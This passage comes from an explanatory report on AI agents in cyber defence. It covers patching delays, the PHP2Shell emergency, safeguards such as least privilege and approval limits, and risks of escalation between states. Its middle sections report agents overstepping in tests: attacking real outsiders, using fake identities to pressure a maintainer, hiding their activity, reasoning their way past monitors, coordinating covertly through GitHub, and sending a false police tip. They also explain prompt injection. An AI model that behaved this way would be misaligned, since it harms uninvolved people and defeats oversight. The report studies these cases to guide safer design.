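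The model leaves out machines that are never patched. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports an estimate by Cisco Talos, a threat research group, that about half of the systems affected by October's flaws in PHP might never get the fix. If half the machines follow the model with T at 2 and the rest are never patched, exposure on day 10 is 50% instead of 0.7%. Many PHP systems were already out of date. Of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 used versions that no longer receive updates, and only 85,000 had the newest release available before the emergency. Version numbers can mislead, because some suppliers add fixes without changing them, but a T of two days is clearly unrealistic for many of these machines.

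The model also assumes that attackers wait for the patch, that the patch works, and that every machine matters equally. In the hospital, the last machine to be patched may well be the most important one, because nobody wants to interrupt it. An exposed machine won't necessarily be compromised, since the exploit may be hard to build or the attacker may never get round to it.

### Why patching is slow

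Dave Chismon of the NCSC said in September that defenders' problems are more political than technical. This helps to explain why T is long, since much of it is the time the hospital takes to approve a patch.

But an organisation can give much of that approval in advance. Phones and browsers already install security updates automatically. The hospital could agree in June that every critical patch for the gateway will be installed the same night, and give the on-call radiologist another way to log in. Agents can also shorten the discussion by listing the machines that run a program, testing the patch on a copy and finding out which departments use the system. Chismon himself thinks defenders can do a lot to make better use of agents.

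None of this is likely to be quick for old or specialised equipment, because a hospital often can't change a scanner's software without the maker's approval. Ordinary office computers face an organisational obstacle, but the hospital has chosen to keep much of it.

### Automated attacks before AI

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the argument about speed is overstated. His MalwareTech essay *Machine Speed is a lie* points out that attacks have been automated for decades. The Morris worm of 1988 infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that one would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to process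 a text the length of his essay.

He accepts that intruders are getting faster, but sees little evidence that AI is the cause. The breakout times CrowdStrike reports were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Criminals mostly buy what they need from other criminals, including stolen access to company networks, and he thinks this is cheaper and works better than building tools with AI.

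His strongest point is that reading alerts faster may not help if the response is still slow. In many organisations, the analysts who spot intruders can't remove them themselves, and other departments have to agree on the response. If removal takes 30 minutes and the intruder spreads to other systems in 29, an agent that reads the alert in a millisecond makes no difference. The Dutch vulnerability institute had this problem in September.

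Hutchins would rather deny intruders the opportunity. Organisations can store passwords where an intruder can't copy them, give every machine a different administrator password and stop ordinary computers from connecting to each other. They can also set existing security software to isolate a machine automatically when it detects password theft, since these alerts are rarely false. A wrongly isolated computer can go back on the network in minutes, but a ransomware attack can't be undone.

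History supports much of this advice. Microsoft patched the flaw behind Slammer six months before the worm appeared, and the flaw behind WannaCry two months before. With T at 30 days, the patch-race formula predicts that only 0.2% of machines would still have been exposed to Slammer, yet the worm infected at least 75,000. Its speed mattered only because so many owners had not installed the patch.

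The reply to Hutchins is that worms repeat one fixed procedure, while an agent can work out what to do in a network it has never seen. He says himself that people still do most of the work between entering a network and controlling it, and agents have now automated that work in tests. He relies on AISI's result for Mythos Preview, which took over a weakly defended range in three of ten attempts, and puts the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the much better protected Zero Energy range was about 2% of his lowest figure, so his argument that hiring people would be cheaper for criminals no longer holds.

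Hutchins's claim that criminals aren't adopting AI at scale also looks outdated, given the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November. But the NCSC agrees with him that ordinary good practice would stop nearly everything it has seen. He seems wrong about how much AI will change attacks, but mostly right about what the hospital should do first. He is also sceptical of defensive agents because they must judge much more ambiguous evidence than an attacker does.

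### The PHP emergency

Around 70% of websites run on PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. The episode tests most of the arguments above because AI-assisted researchers found the danger, people had to fix it, and attackers knew something was coming.

#### Two years to agree on a fix

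The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds much of PHP's development, describes a delay in fixing one flaw in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes to software that other people maintained. The security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix, and the few people who understood that part of the code were busy with other work. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

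AI ended the argument on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme, reported a way to exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The Foundation then made fixing it its top priority, and the patch was ready ten weeks later.

This case supports Chismon's argument, since the obstacle for two years was a committee that couldn't agree. It also supports the reply to that argument, because proof that the flaw was exploitable persuaded people to act. The two reports on one day are an example of overlapping discovery, which favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But it helps only if the defenders finish first, and ten weeks gave an attacker with a similar AI model plenty of time to find the same flaw.

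#### The leak and the release

The developers gave the patch to large hosting companies and other distributors in advance, so that much of the web would be safe before attackers could study it. The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, when their catalogue numbers began circulating online. Greig reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The Foundation also says that Chainguard, a security company with early access, published the fix before the official release, which let attackers examine it while most users were still waiting for it. The developers brought the release forward by a day.

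*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit the flaws began on 17 October, four days before the patch, so some attackers already knew about them. These attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. In the patch-race model, every machine is exposed to an exploit that arrives this early, whatever the value of T.

Defenders then had to install the fix, and website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An agent with a good inventory of the network could have answered all three questions in minutes. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they patched, and some Japanese banks also went offline.

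#### What attackers managed to do

Attackers made millions of attempts within a day. Constantin (2026) reported on 22 October, in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed. The BSI is Germany's cyber security agency. A day later the operators of a botnet had joined in, but Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, still knew of no confirmed compromise. The security analyst Sanabria found that none of the public exploits seemed to work. The firms Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working exploits but kept them private.

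The first serious intrusions came to light within a week.

- On 25 October attackers with suspected links to China took over 25 servers, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24.
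- Attackers reached password data and login secrets at a European government body, with signs that they had used AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

The evidence that the attackers used AI in the first case is circumstantial. Dream, the security company that investigated it, found an AI coding tool on the attackers' machines and thought the style of nearly 40 scripts pointed to AI. The attackers started with about 19,000 devices, narrowed them to 240 and took over 25. A conventional automated program seems to have carried out the attacks, which fits Hutchins's view that attackers automate without needing AI at every step. But these attackers built their own exploit while the public ones still didn't work, and AI probably helped them.

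#### Emergency or overreaction?

The mass compromise that many people feared did not happen in October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits this partly to the secret disclosure to large hosts, which mostly stayed secret, and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that most of the web had not been compromised.

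The small number of known victims doesn't settle the question. Operators patched quickly because of the warnings, so nobody can say how many would have lost their servers otherwise. Spies may also have broken in undetected and still have access. The clearest lesson is that when an exploit is hard to build, far fewer servers can be compromised than are exposed. That difficulty protected PHP's users in October, but it is a poor defence to rely on as models get better at building exploits.

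The researchers had not found all of PHP's flaws. On 19 November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical ones, including one that existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). A related flaw had become public two days after the October release and was still unpatched on the morning of 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Four days later, Arghire (2026) described another flaw that reopened the same attack path, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

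Whether PHP reaches the point where searching for flaws favours defence depends largely on its small security team. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a person has to read and test each report before the team reaches a verdict. Barron (2026) writes in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that the Foundation has hired more people, including one on a short-term grant to deal with the influx of reports from AI tools. The security team is also moving to majority decisions, which will probably help PHP's users as much as another model that finds flaws would.

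## How can defensive agents cause harm, and what limits them?

Faster containment and patching would help defenders, but this requires letting software change working systems. An agent that can disable accounts and disconnect machines can harm a hospital as badly as an intruder can. It might misjudge a situation, fall under an attacker's control or go beyond its task, and several agents might mislead each other. Few organisations let agents act on their own yet, so most of the evidence comes from conventional security software, tests of AI models, and AI tools used for other work.

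### The same mistake on every machine

The largest accident with defensive software so far happened on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, the program its customers run on their computers to detect intrusions. The accident did not involve AI agents. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and many GP practices in England lost access to patient records.

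The update was a file of detection rules. Falcon supplied 20 values for these rules to check, but a new rule tried to read a 21st. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because earlier rules accepted any value in that position. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, as security software often does so that it can watch other programs and resist tampering. A bad read there crashes the whole machine.

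CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but many crashed machines kept crashing before they could fetch the correction. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. If all 2,000 of the hospital's computers crashed and each took 15 minutes to repair, the work would take 500 hours, or just over two days for ten technicians working without a break.

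A swarm could spread a bad decision in the same way. If every agent runs the same model and that model wrongly classifies a new scheduling program as malicious, the agents may all quarantine the program at once. Agents that share a model tend to share its errors, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the decision was right.

One safeguard is a staged rollout. The hospital could send each update to 20 machines, then to 200 an hour later, and then to the rest. Falcon's fault crashed machines almost immediately, so the first 20 would have revealed it. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the program itself, but it sent rule files to everyone at once to counter the latest attacks. It has since started staging those too. However, staging leaves most machines without the new protection for longer, and it misses slow faults, such as one that only appears when payroll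 runs at the end of the month.

Another safeguard is diversity. If half the computers on each ward run one security product and half run another, a faulty update to one product leaves the other half working. The hospital then has to pay for two products and train its staff on both.

Rollback, or returning a machine to its previous state, works only if the machine can still carry out the order. To avoid this problem when changing a distant router's settings, network engineers have the router restore the old settings after a few minutes unless they reconnect and confirm the new ones. Agents could make many of their changes in the same way.

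### When an attacker controls the agent

An agent learns about a network largely from text, some of which attackers write. The usernames they type at a login page and the requests they send to a website end up in the records the agent reads. A language model receives those records together with its instructions and can't reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore hide a sentence in the records that the model treats as an order, and doesn't need to break into the agent to do it. This technique is called prompt injection.

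Attackers can also steal an agent's credentials. If the hospital's agent can disable any account, its credentials are worth more to an attacker than a technician's. An attacker using them would also be hard to spot, because the records would show what looked like the agent's normal defensive work.

The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how an organisation's own AI tool can help an intruder. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October put the impact at about $6.3 billion. The company suspected that the attacker had used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service and submit unauthorised withdrawals. It had found no sign that the secret keys to its wallets had leaked.

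A fuller account followed in November. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool among the steps in the attack. An engineer downloaded a malicious technical test during the fake recruitment process, according to *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026). The attackers then moved between developers' devices until they reached a service that authorises wallet transactions. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's AI tools helped them reach the wallet engineers' devices.

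Binance's account is preliminary, and Makhana Mornings points out that it does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft. The hijacked tool was also not a defensive agent. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the victim's AI was the only new element, since the other steps did not need AI. His point matters to a hospital because a defensive swarm is also an internal AI tool, with more access than most.

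*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers after the theft. Least privilege limits the damage beforehand by giving each agent only the access its job requires. If the agent on each of the hospital's machines can isolate only that machine, a thief who captures one agent can disconnect one computer, whereas capturing a central coordinator that can isolate any machine would let the thief disconnect all 2,000. Credentials that expire after ten minutes also give a thief less time to use them.

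Separate approval means that the agent requesting an action can't authorise it. The approver should not read the same text as the requesting agent, or one poisoned sentence could mislead both. The approver can be a simple program that accepts a short list of requests and refuses, for example, to disable more than three accounts in an hour. A captured agent could still get three doctors locked out in that hour, but no more. These restrictions also prevent the swarm from improvising against an attack that nobody planned for.

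### When an agent goes beyond its task

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, by pursuing its objective in ways its operators did not intend. The most serious public evidence comes from a test by AISI in July 2026.

#### The AISI test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, across seven models, in which agents tried to solve a security challenge on a cyber range. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

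In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm to anyone.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as people intend, needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

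The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them three days later, on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

#### Would clearer instructions have helped?

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying the attack in simulation. On long tasks, Mythos 5 works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample.

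The researchers then added a section telling the agent not to attack. That stopped most attacks, but the agent still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even 3% would be too high for an agent with access to a hospital's accounts.

They also tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less. Three of those four were newer Anthropic models, which is encouraging, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so it is hard to know how well they would behave without that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning fabricated results.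 It might act differently on a network it took to be real.

Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad arguments that the target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that it can mislead software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. A hospital would do better to monitor what its agents do and block forbidden connections, because neither measure depends on the agents' reasoning.

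#### Smaller oversteps on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on milder cases from its own tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
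- using services that shorten web addresses to evade the limits of a page-fetching tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and these cases much less serious than its earlier security incidents. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts were reviewed, so readers can't estimate how often agents overstep.

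In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. According to a report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model sent Philadelphia police an invented sighting related to an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, 81 days after the model sent it.

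A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps like this. Listing what an agent may do and blocking everything else is safer, although it will sometimes stop the agent from doing something useful.

Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence would be a problem in a blue agent too. If the hospital's approval program blocked the agent from disabling a doctor's account, the agent might lock the doctor out anyway by changing the password.

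An agent can also cause harm if it is told that it has no access to real systems but the access has not been removed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare. However, only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer review.

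All these cases come from tests or internal use, not from a deployed defence. AISI's agents were trying to break into something, with safeguards off, so a blue agent with a narrower job might overstep less often. Test results for blue agents would be much more useful to a hospital. Until it has them, it should ensure that the environment prevents harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, a principle that AISI (2026) now applies to its own tests. AISI is tightening its control of internet access and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Anthropic has cut live internet access from its internal tests until it confirms that its new monitoring is reliable.

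### Failures that no single agent causes

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They describe six ways in which groups of agents fail, even when one organisation controls them all. An agent may pass an error to others, which build on it. Agents may misread each other or get stuck in a loop of messages. They may adopt each other's conclusions instead of checking them, or make wrong assumptions about what the others know. Agents built on similar models may fail on the same input, and agents with separate objectives may work against each other. The paper explains how to look for these failures but does not measure how common they are.

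#### Cascades

Suppose an agent wrongly isolates the server that stores the hospital's patient records. Computers on the wards keep trying to reach it, and the failed connections look like an intruder scanning the network. Other agents then isolate the ward computers, which disrupts more programs and triggers more alarms.

If each wrong isolation causes R further ones on average, and R is below 1, the expected total is:

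1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

One mistake leads to two isolated machines in total when R is 0.5, and to ten when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the cascade may continue until there are no machines left to isolate. Making agents slightly more sensitive could therefore have little visible effect for a long time and then shut down the hospital on a busy day.

Agents can lower R by recording their actions where other agents can see them and recognise their side effects. The hospital can also set a limit, such as ten isolations in ten minutes, after which the swarm must wait for a person. This limit would delay necessary isolations if real ransomware were spreading to fifty machines, and an intruder could use it up by provoking false alarms. The swarm should therefore alert someone as soon as it reaches the limit, and the limit should exempt machines that show unmistakable signs of attack, such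 as starting to encrypt thousands of files.

Conventional software has already failed in a similar way. Amazon's cloud service had a long outage in October 2025. It began when two copies of a program that updates a database service's internet addresses interfered with each other. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address. Both copies were following their rules, but neither could repair the result, so engineers had to intervene.

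#### Cooperation nobody planned

In AISI's July test, agents cooperated in an unexpected way. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used, so one agent's overstep made it easier for the next to overstep too. A hospital that monitors only the official channel between its agents would miss this kind of cooperation, because agents can also leave messages in shared files, tickets and logs.

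#### Who is responsible

Suppose the water company's agent sends a false warning, the hospital's approval program accepts it, and an agent from a security company disconnects the pharmacy. Each organisation can say its own part worked correctly. Even the CrowdStrike outage, which involved a single supplier and an obvious fault, led to a dispute over responsibility. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's own decisions.

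The hospital can settle some of this before it turns the agents on by naming a person responsible for each kind of action and agreeing with its suppliers on who pays for mistakes. It also needs a record of each agent's actions that the agents can't alter.

### Matching authority to reversibility

These safeguards cost money and take time, so applying all of them to every action would be wasteful. A hospital can instead give agents more freedom to take actions that people can easily undo.

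| Level | Examples at the hospital | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read login records, copy evidence | The agent, on systems it has permission to read |
| Advise | Recommend taking the staff gateway offline tonight | A person |
| Act reversibly | Disable a technician's account for an hour, isolate an office computer | The agent, within set limits, with a person reviewing it soon afterwards |
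| Act irreversibly | Wipe a workstation, delete an account's files | A named person, beforehand |

Most of the security centres in Kohgadai's survey are at the second level. The lower levels still carry some risk. An agent that only observes can leak patient data if an attacker captures the agent, and busy staff may accept an agent's advice without reading it.

It is difficult to decide which actions count as reversible. Reconnecting the patient records server takes seconds, but a doctor who can't check a patient's allergies while it is disconnected may give the wrong drug. The hospital should therefore treat disconnecting it as irreversible, and do the same for the directory server and anything that delivers treatment. CrowdStrike's update also looked easy to reverse, but the machines that needed the correction couldn't download it. Sending data outside the hospital is irreversible because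 nobody can take it back. Entering another organisation's machines is also irreversible because the hospital can't know what it will disrupt, just as Welchia's creator evidently didn't know.

Whether an agent should act at once or wait for approval can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the intrusion is real. D is the net benefit of acting now if it is real, and C is the harm done before someone undoes the action if it isn't. Acting now is better when:

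p/(1 − p) > C/D

In the earlier example of the technician's account, the odds of an intrusion were 3 to 1 given the evidence. If locking out an honest technician for an hour does a tenth of the harm that quick action would prevent, the agent should act at any odds above 0.1 to 1, so it should disable the account. If wrongly taking down the directory server does ten times as much harm as quick action would prevent, the agent should act only at odds above 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but the hospital's managers can rank its systems in advance much better than an agent can during an attack.

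An agent should also have to perform well before it is given more autonomy. The hospital could let it only advise for several months and compare its recommendations with the analysts' conclusions. KEEP, which often restored the wrong machines in simulation, would remain limited to advising. Even an agent with more autonomy needs people to review its work promptly. If the technician's account is restored automatically after an hour and nobody has looked at the case, the intruder also regains access to it.

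### What governments recommend

In spring 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It covers agents in general, not just those that defend networks, and groups the risks into five categories: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, connections between agents, and unclear accountability.

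The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and extend an agent's access gradually, without ever giving it unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. People should approve actions with serious consequences, and the system's designers should decide which actions those are. Otherwise, a mistaken or hijacked agent could decide that it needed no approval. The agencies also put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

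This is good advice for an agent that orders bandages, where a delay until morning does little harm, but it is less complete for one that fights intruders, because delay can also cause serious harm. The guidance is also voluntary, so it does little to stop a supplier from promising faster results by skipping the checks.

The UK government announced further measures on 12 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will expand the use of advanced AI to protect its systems, after two pilots helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports the AI minister's claim that a central monitoring service has cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. That is a large improvement, but still far from the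 "hours" the NCSC asked for in December.

Other measures deal with agents that go wrong. The government will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals, to address AI systems that escape human oversight. It will also look at how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. The NCSC and AISI are working on how to respond to incidents involving agents, because these could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

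In October these were mostly plans, and Parliament, technical experts and operators still had to work out the details. Reporting near misses looks the most useful. The false police tip and the malicious code that the maintainer refused did no known damage, so a rule that covered only harmful incidents might have missed both. But organisations can report only the incidents they notice. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting needs oversight of agents while they run, and gave the example of an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal that took months to detect and disclose. Her company sells security products, but the Philadelphia case supports her argument.

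Richard Wainwright of Okta, another security company, called for kill switches to be considered in the Bill. An off switch would have limited the damage from a cascade, but it would also attract intruders, who could use it to turn off the whole defence. A decentralised swarm is also harder to stop, because some agents may not receive the order. One solution is to make each agent's authority expire, so that it goes back to observing if it hasn't heard from the hospital's staff for a set time. An intruder could force agents into this state by cutting communications, so the hospital would still need a few basic protections that work without them.

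### Does human approval give back the speed?

Waiting for human approval could take away the speed that is the main reason to use a swarm. Intruders often move beyond the first machine before anyone opens the alert, so an agent that needed permission for every step would often get it too late. In the fastest case CrowdStrike reported, the intruder moved on within 27 seconds, too quickly for any person to intervene.

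Frequent requests would also make approval less careful. If the swarm sent a hundred requests a night and each took five minutes to consider, one person would need more than eight hours to review them. That person would start approving requests without reading them, so the hospital would still have the delay of waiting for approval and the risk of a harmful action going ahead.

The objection holds against requiring human approval for every action, but it is much weaker against requiring approval only for irreversible ones. Agents can still disable an account or isolate an office computer in seconds, and speed matters most for these actions. Most irreversible steps can wait once the machine is isolated. Wiping an infected workstation that has already been cut off gains very little if done immediately instead of a few hours later, and waiting preserves the evidence.

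Waiting for approval does matter for the few systems that are both urgent to protect and dangerous to disconnect. An intruder who reaches the directory server may need only five minutes to create new accounts and spread across the hospital. An on-call manager who receives one clear question with the evidence attached will answer faster than an analyst working through a queue, but not within 27 seconds. The hospital has to accept some risk, either from the intruder while it waits for approval or from an agent that acts without it.

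The hospital can reduce that risk by changing the network so that more actions are reversible. Agents could block connections from the gateway to the directory server while logins on the wards keep working, which would stop an intruder from outside and inconvenience only the staff working from home. If each ward keeps a recent read-only copy of its patients' records, doctors can still check for allergies when an agent disconnects the main server, and the hospital can let the agent disconnect it without waking someone to approve it.

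## Could automated cyber conflict escalate between states?

A hospital can decide how its own agents respond to an intruder, but it cannot control how another country's agents react. Escalation, a rise in the severity or scope of a conflict, can happen without anyone wanting it, and could happen within minutes if both sides let software respond. States have hacked each other more and more aggressively since the 1980s, but no publicly known cyberattack by one state has led another to reply with military force. Many explanations for this restraint depend on people hesitating, investigating and changing their minds, so those explanations may not apply to agents.

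### Routes to an unintended conflict

#### Defence that looks like attack

A government may learn most about what foreign hackers are planning by hacking them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) hacked computers that Chinese operators used for intrusions. The agency learned the operators' past victims, intended targets and tools. This information was useful for defence, but anyone in China who found the intrusion would have seen only a foreign spy agency inside an important network.

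In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the political scientist Ben Buchanan argues that governments often intrude for defensive reasons like these, and that their targets are unlikely to believe it. His argument extends the security dilemma, an older idea in international relations that other states can see one state's defensive measures as a threat and respond accordingly (Defense One, 2017).

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a crisis between the United States and China might grow, explains why the target of an intrusion can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. Powerful cyberattacks usually need months of preparation inside the target's network, and that preparation looks the same as spying. An intruder can also switch from one to the other without any visible sign. There is some evidence that the hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 began as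 spies.

Governments search their networks harder in a crisis, so they find more intruders just when they are most afraid of an attack. A defensive swarm could make this worse by searching every ministry in an afternoon and reporting fifty intrusions. Some might be years old, but together they would look like the start of an attack.

Agents might also break into foreign networks without orders. In AISI's July test, some agents attacked outsiders without being told to. If a government's agent broke into a foreign ministry's network, the ministry would probably assume that someone had ordered the attack.

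#### Retaliation against the wrong country

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. After several weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them. An agent ordered to strike back immediately would have hit an internet provider in the Gulf. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) lists the case, known as Solar Sunrise, among damaging campaigns by teenagers with few resources.

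Attackers also plant false evidence. The software that disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but the United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack. Software that identifies attackers by their code is easy to fool this way, because a forger can study the same code. Even an agent that correctly traced an attack to a particular machine might retaliate against another victim, since attackers often work from hijacked computers.

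#### Pressure to strike before access disappears

A military that has secretly broken into an enemy's supply system might want to save that access for a war. If the access has a 90% chance of surviving the next month, waiting carries little risk. If the enemy then deploys agents that hunt for intruders and the chance falls to 20%, the military will probably lose the access before using it. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, warn that this "use-or-lose" pressure could tempt states to attack early once they expect a war. Better defensive agents would help by leaving attackers with fewer ways in, but would also increase the pressure to use those that remain.

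The danger is greatest when nuclear weapons are involved. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) points out that a state might feel this pressure because it fears that hackers could disable its nuclear forces, whether or not they can. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, tested such fears in a wargame with 580 human players. Fear of being hacked gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. Players who trusted their own exploits attacked the other side's forces more aggressively. Vulnerable command systems also encouraged players to delegate launch decisions in advance or automate them, so fear of cyberattack may lead governments to remove people from nuclear launch decisions.

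#### Damage to third parties

In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid malicious software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread by itself and soon disabled computers around the world, including some in Russia. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites reported losses of $300 million each for the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx, and an estimated total of $10 billion.

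Healey and Jervis count NotPetya among the mistakes that surprised the attackers. It could have drawn a dozen countries into a war they had no part in. Instead, the British and American governments took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly, and the United States followed with sanctions. The case is good evidence that automated attacks spill over and that governments can absorb a very expensive accident without fighting over it. An agent that respects its limits could be more selective than NotPetya because it can work out whose network it is in.

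### How fast could an exchange grow?

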